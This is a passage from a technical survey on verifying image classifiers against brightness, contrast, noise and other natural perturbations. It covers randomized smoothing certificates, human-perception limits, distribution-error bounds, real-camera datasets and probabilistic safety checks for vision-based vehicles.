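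For brightness, this reproduces the earlier result. Let h be the probability of the correct class. For any base network, Φ⁻¹(h) falls by at most 1/σ per unit of brightness shift. It starts at 2.33 when h = 0.99 and reaches zero when h = 0.5, so the brightness must shift by at least 2.33σ, or 0.70, before the predicted class can change.

For more complicated combinations, the method estimates the largest possible rate of change from random samples. It only has to do this once for each network and type of perturbation. Korzh and colleagues then tested 500 ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 noisy copies of each.

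| Change | Range | Korzh and colleagues | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% (TSS) |
| Brightness and contrast | ±0.4, factor 0.6 to 1.4 | 62% | 59% (TSS) |
| Gamma | 0.5 to 1 | 66% | 61% (Muravev and Petiushko) |
| Gamma | 1 to 2 | 66% | 54% (Muravev and Petiushko) |
| Gamma and contrast | 0.8 to 1.4, factor 0.6 to 2 | 62% | none |
| Contrast, brightness and translation | factor 0.8 to 1.2, ±0.2, 15 pixels | 6% | none |

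The lead over TSS is too small to be meaningful with 500 images, and the original TSS paper reported 61.4% for brightness and contrast. The gains for gamma are more substantial, and the combination of gamma and contrast is new in this comparison. The last row combines three kinds of noise. Here the base network often gives the correct class a probability below one half, in which case the method cannot certify anything.

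The stated confidence of 99.9% covers the estimate of the top-class probability. It does not include the error in the numerical estimate of the rate of change, although Korzh and colleagues report that this error becomes insignificant with enough samples.

### Which classifier gets the guarantee

| Method | Applies to | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors, n fixed in advance | The network itself | Upper limit on the failure probability | As chosen |
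| PRoA | The network itself | Failure probability above or below δ | As chosen, with early stopping |
| Multi-level splitting | The network itself | Estimate of a very small failure probability | Depends on reaching every failure region |
| RoMA | The network itself | Estimate of the failure probability | Depends on an assumed tail |
| TSS | The smoothed classifier | Same answer for every θ in a range | 99.9% per image |
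| General Lipschitz | The smoothed classifier | Same answer for every θ in a range | 99.9% per image, apart from numerical error |

The brightness classifier that fails only at shifts between 0.28 and 0.30 shows how much the second column matters. Suppose that it is right at every other shift, including those beyond 0.3, and that no pixels are clipped. Counting errors under uniform shifts from −0.3 to 0.3 would eventually give its failure probability of 3.3%. Smoothing it with σ = 0.2 puts only 1.4% of the noise into the failing range, so the smoothed classifier is provably right for every shift up to 0.44, including 0.29, where the original network always fails. This guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it is lost if an engineer certifies that version and installs the original.

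Deploying the smoothed version takes a lot of computation, because every answer requires a vote. Classifying 100 noisy copies of each frame at 30 frames a second takes 3,000 runs a second. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a desktop graphics card ran MobileNet about 950 times a second and the vision transformer about 140 times. A vote of 100 copies can also give the wrong answer near the edge of the certified range, where the correct class may have only slightly more than half the probability. This is not a concern at a shift of 0.29, because the base network misclassifies only 4% of the copies.

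## Choosing the range and the distribution, and checking them against the world

Every guarantee described so far depends on numbers that somebody chose, such as a brightness range of ±0.3 or a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the brightness on a real runway varies by ±0.5, a correct proof for ±0.3 doesn't cover all the conditions in which the classifier will operate. For the wildfire detector, the sensor's production tolerances supplied part of the range. Daylight and weather have no such tolerances, so engineers need other ways to choose and check the numbers.

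### Limits from human eyesight

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the range by human performance, on the principle that a change that does not affect people's ability to recognise an object should not affect the network's either. To find out how much change people tolerate, the researchers ran an experiment with about 2,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, with 1,000 changed photographs for each, and five people judged every picture. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

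The same brightness shift can ruin one picture and improve another, so Hu and colleagues measure the visible effect instead of the parameter. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares a changed image with the original and estimates how good it will look to a person. A VIF of 1 means no loss of quality, so they define visual change as 1 − VIF, or zero if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture. They then sort the photographs by visual change and find where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. A second threshold is where people's answers become less consistent with those for the originals.

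| Change | Accuracy holds up to | Consistency holds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These thresholds apply to one task and one kind of image. For JPEG compression, people tolerated a visual change of 0.94 on ordinary photographs but only 0.60 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. The thresholds also depend on the design of the experiment. People who had longer than 200 milliseconds would probably tolerate more. Because the threshold is the point where a statistical test detects a drop, an experiment with fewer participants would tend to detect it only at a larger visual change, and so set a stricter requirement for the network.

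To use such a threshold in a proof, an engineer has to turn it into a parameter range for each image. For brightness, the engineer computes the visual change at many closely spaced shifts and gives the verifier the interval in which that change stays below 0.87. Hu and colleagues instead sample parameters at random within the tolerated range and require the network to be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

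Some of these networks had almost no chance of passing. A standard ResNet50 was 99.53% accurate on the original photographs and 99.08% accurate on those with Gaussian noise. The allowance for sampling error was about one percentage point, so to pass, the network would have had to be more than 100% accurate on the noisy photographs. The failures on CIFAR-10 are more convincing because one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

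The thresholds also show that ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of artificially altered photographs, changes brightness more than people tolerate but does not cover the full range of noise, blur and frost that they do tolerate. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet-C and still fail on noisy pictures that people recognise easily.

Limits based on human perception describe what a network ought to handle, which may differ from what it will encounter. In thick fog, neither a pilot nor a network can recognise an aircraft 200 metres away, so the requirement excludes those images, but the camera will still produce them. The system then needs another safeguard, such as an option to report that it cannot see.

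### Counterexamples that an expert could not label

If the range is too wide, a verifier may report errors that no expert would call errors. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with pixel balls of radius 0.03 and 0.05. In one of their examples, a handwritten 0 already looks a little like a 6. The perturbation makes it look more like one, and the network classifies it as a 6.

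Experts cannot inspect thousands of images, so Afzal and colleagues used a committee of classifiers instead, with 9 for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label is acceptable if about 30% of the committee chooses it, so an ambiguous image can have several acceptable labels. If the network's answer is one of them, the counterexample counts as a false alarm.

The paper gives false-alarm rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only the first test in each group. Its counts across all the networks give 5.7% and 3.4%. The researchers also checked the first test in each group by eye and overruled the committee in both directions. Their corrected counts for those tests give about 11% and 6%.

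They also tried a more lenient query, which lets the network return any label the committee accepts for the original image. The first digit network's rate of false alarms, again judged by eye, fell to 3.2%. But the number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000 images, so ambiguity explains few of this network's failures.

Large natural changes probably cause more false alarms than small pixel balls. Heavy blur can erase the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1, and full-strength haze makes all traffic signs identical. A committee of classifiers may label such images unreliably, because classifiers trained on the same data as the network may make the same mistakes and confirm a wrong answer. Thresholds measured on people avoid this problem but require an experiment for each task.

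### Estimating the distribution

A probabilistic requirement also depends on how often each value of θ occurs. The most direct way to measure this is to mount the camera, place a board with known grey patches in view, and compute θ from each test frame. For a brightness shift, θ is the average difference between the recorded patches and their values in the clean picture. The same frames can be used to check the perturbation function, because if dark and bright patches change by different amounts, the real change was not a uniform shift.

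The mix of conditions in a test campaign rarely matches that of normal use. Suppose that brightness shifts above 0.25 occur in 1% of daytime frames and 10% of frames at dusk. They will then occur in about 1.5% of frames from a campaign with 5% of its frames at dusk, but in 3.7% of frames from a service that runs at dusk 30% of the time. An engineer can correct for this using operating logs, which record the time, place and weather of each journey. The engineer estimates a distribution for each condition from the test frames and weights it by how often the condition appears in the logs. The correction does not work for conditions that the campaign never included.

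A declared operating domain lists the conditions in which operators may use the system, such as daylight and visibility above five kilometres. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers to define such a domain, which it calls the operational design domain. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, covers the next step, which is using formal methods such as verification to assess a neural network's robustness.

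Declaring a domain can remove rare and difficult values of θ from the requirement, but only if something stops the system from running outside that domain. A rule about visibility, for example, needs a visibility sensor or an operator who checks the weather report. The declaration doesn't specify how often each permitted value occurs. An engineer who doesn't know these frequencies can require a correct answer for every value in the domain, or use a set of distributions.

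### The cost of a wrong distribution

Let D be the assumed distribution, D′ the true one, and F the set of values of θ at which the network fails. The total variation distance between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of values:

TV(D, D′) = max |D(A) − D′(A)|, over all sets A.

F is one of these sets, so the failure probabilities D(F) and D′(F) cannot differ by more than this distance:

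D′(F) ≤ D(F) + TV(D, D′).

If a verifier has proved that the failure probability under D is at most 0.001, and the distance is 0.05, the proof guarantees only that the true failure probability is at most 0.051. Almost all of that bound comes from uncertainty about the distribution, so a more precise verifier would hardly lower it. If the network fails at some particular brightness, the true failure probability could be close to the bound, because a distance of 0.05 allows an extra 5% of journeys to occur at exactly that brightness.

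Reducing the distance takes a lot of data. If an engineer sorts brightness shifts into 20 bins and estimates the probability of each from n independent observations, the average distance between the estimated and the true bin probabilities is at most ½√(19/n). Frames from the same journey share the same light, so they are not independent. If the light stayed constant during each of Airbus's 400 flights, n would be 400 and the limit about 0.11. Reducing the limit to 0.001 would take nearly five million flights.

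The bound is often too pessimistic, because it covers the worst case, in which the whole difference between the distributions falls where the network fails. For the classifier that fails only at shifts between 0.28 and 0.30, suppose the engineer assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 when the true value is 0.15, and both distributions are cut off at ±0.3. The distance between them is 0.17, so the bound on the failure probability is about 17%, while the true probability is 0.86%.

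Comparing the two densities works better here. The true density is at most 8.5 times the assumed one everywhere, so the true failure probability is at most 8.5 times the 0.12% found under the assumed density, or about 1%.

A worst-case proof for part of the range can make most of the distribution irrelevant. In the earlier example, branch and bound proved that the classifier is right for every shift from −0.3 to 0.276, so the engineer only needs to know how often the shift falls outside that interval. If it stays inside on all of 300 independent flights, the failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution.

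For sensor noise, the total variation bound is too loose to be useful in practice. If the true σ is 10% higher than the engineer assumed, the distance between the two distributions exceeds 0.99 for an image with 3,072 independent pixel values, because the total noise in a single image is enough to distinguish them. Yet the failure probability of the linear classifier described earlier would rise only from 0.01% to 0.036%.

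### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

Wang, Webb and Rainforth are more optimistic in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. They report that robustness carries over well between perturbation distributions, so developers do not need to know the exact one. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images for networks trained in four ways. All the noise is uniform and independent for each pixel value, and the strong noise is about three times as large as the weak noise. The attack may change pixels by as much as the weak noise does.

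| Training | No noise | Weak noise | Strong noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Weak noise | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Strong noise | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Attacked images | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Overestimating the noise is safer than underestimating it. The network trained on strong noise is 88.1% accurate under weak noise, but the one trained on weak noise drops to 76.0% under strong noise. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, a network trained with Cauchy noise, which often takes extreme values, also did reasonably well under uniform noise. The researchers advise developers to choose a training distribution broad enough to include every change that concerns them.

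That is sensible advice for training, but it does not replace the total variation bound. A network may do well under several kinds of noise and still fail under another. The experiments compare only noise that changes every pixel independently, so they provide no evidence that training on noise prepares a network for a low sun. They also measure error rates of around 10%. Meeting a requirement of 0.1% depends much more on rare values of θ, and two distributions that give similar average accuracy can differ greatly in how often those values occur.

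### Synthetic changes and real photographs

An accurate distribution over θ is of little use if T(x; θ) does not resemble the real change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to real ones.

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images also tend to be more accurate on unusual ones. To account for this, Taori and colleagues define a network's effective robustness as its accuracy on unusual images minus the accuracy expected of a standard network that does equally well on ordinary images. For example, if standard networks with 80% accuracy on ordinary images typically reach 68% on unusual ones, a network that also scores 80% on ordinary images but reaches 70% on unusual ones has an effective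 robustness of 2 percentage points.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" compared robustness to synthetic changes with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by repeating the original procedure. The correlation was only 0.24 for corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Some corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on new datasets better, but training on these two changes did not give networks substantial effective robustness there.

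Training against attacks made networks steadier from one video frame to the next than standard networks of equal accuracy. On one collection of neighbouring frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But the training also lowered their accuracy so much that they still did worse overall. In a comparison of ResNet50 models, those trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the same frames than the model without such training.

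ImageNetV2 is a poor test of a brightness formula because it contains different photographs rather than the same objects under different light. The low correlation shows that robustness to corruptions does not protect a network against every kind of new data, but it leaves open whether robustness to synthetic darkening carries over to real darkening. The study also covers only networks from 2020 or earlier.

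#### Photographs with controlled light and camera settings

Researchers have built newer datasets by changing the light and the camera settings directly. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off. They also varied the camera's sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. They found that the synthetic changes developers usually add to training images do not cover this variation. Adding the real variation to the training images made a network more robust on both ImageNet-ES and the synthetic ImageNet-C.

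A screen produces its own light, so switching on a lamp mostly adds reflected light to a photograph of it. This is closer to the brightness formula x + b than to a change in the light on an object. Baek, Han and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, from objects that emit no light (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025). It has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 images under six lighting conditions. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the camera photographed printed images, which makes the effect of the room's lighting more realistic.

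Neither dataset gives a failure probability for normal use. The test sets give equal weight to 27 manual combinations of camera settings. At the same light level, the brightest combination produces a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest, and automatic exposure would avoid most of these combinations. Some photographs in ImageNet-ES have lost essential features of the object, which brings back the problem of images that nobody could label. The 30,000 pictures with automatic exposure in ImageNet-ES Diverse are closer to ordinary use, but the six lighting conditions still have equal weight.

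A system can also try to avoid bad images instead of making the network tolerate them. Lens, the method in the 2025 paper, takes pictures with different camera settings and keeps the one with the highest network confidence. The paper reports accuracy improvements of up to 47.58%. A probabilistic requirement for such a system needs a new perturbation distribution, because the settings now depend on the network. The method may also select a picture that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

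An engineer can check a perturbation function directly with pairs of photographs of the same scene, one with a lamp on and one with it off. The engineer uses the lit photograph as x and finds the θ for which T(x; θ) is closest to the dark one. The network then classifies both T(x; θ) and the real dark photograph. If the network often fails only on the real one, the perturbation function omits something important, and a proof over θ will omit it too.

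Such comparisons are harder across published datasets. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that studies with real cameras usually have no severity scale that matches those of synthetic test sets. An engineer who knows how a network performs at ISO 16,000 cannot tell from that alone which level of synthetic noise to compare it with.

### From one image to a whole vehicle

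A failure probability for one image does not directly give the probability of an accident. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, connect the two in three steps:

1. They divide the vehicle's possible states, such as its position and speed, into small cells. In each cell they record the perception system's estimates and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each possible estimate.
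2. A program called a probabilistic model checker combines these intervals with the control rule and the equations of motion. It assumes the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow and calculates a lower limit, 1 − β, on the probability that the vehicle completes its task safely.
3. In a new environment, they record new estimates and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the new error rates still lie within the old intervals.

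With confidence 1 − γ, the vehicle is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If the old intervals do not fit the new environment, the analysis guarantees nothing, so the overall probability of an unsafe run can be as high as β + γ. This resembles the total variation bound, where an error in the assumed distribution also adds to the proven failure probability. Wider intervals are more likely to fit a new environment, but they also make the model checker consider worse cases, which lowers the guaranteed probability of safety.

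In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps. The researchers collected 200 estimates in each cell. Even if a particular error never occurs in 200 estimates, a 95% interval still allows it a probability of up to 1.8%. If one such error were enough to cause a crash, the vehicle could crash in up to 84% of runs. But it could recover from most errors, and the model checker guaranteed success from the starting point in at least 69% of runs. The vehicle succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs.

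The guarantee also depends heavily on the size of the cells. In a separate comparison, halving their width raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same vehicle, so a low rate may be due to a coarse model rather than a dangerous vehicle.

In the other experiment, a network estimated the position of a simulated car from noisy images, and the car had to gather speed in a valley to climb a hill. The guaranteed success rate was 99.91% from two starting points, but in both the car started close to the goal and at or near its top speed.

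The check for new environments worked well on clear cases. In the waypoint experiment, the confidence 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78 when the errors followed the original distribution. It fell to zero when the estimates had a bias of 2.45 units or more, and with those biases the vehicle succeeded in at most about half of its runs. The researchers excluded smaller biases, for which an engineer most needs the check, because they could not establish whether those environments still matched the model.

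The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires. Peper and colleagues reported the median over all the cells because cells with little data gave very low values. But the theorem applies only if every cell fits at the same time, and the confidence in that cannot be higher than the confidence in the worst cell.

Peper and colleagues' model draws new environmental conditions at every step, so it can underestimate the danger of bad lighting that lasts a whole journey. An engineer could instead build a separate model for each lighting condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in the operating logs. If the vehicle fails on 0.1% of journeys by day and 2% at dusk, a service that makes 30% of its journeys at dusk and the rest by day would fail on about 0.7% of them.
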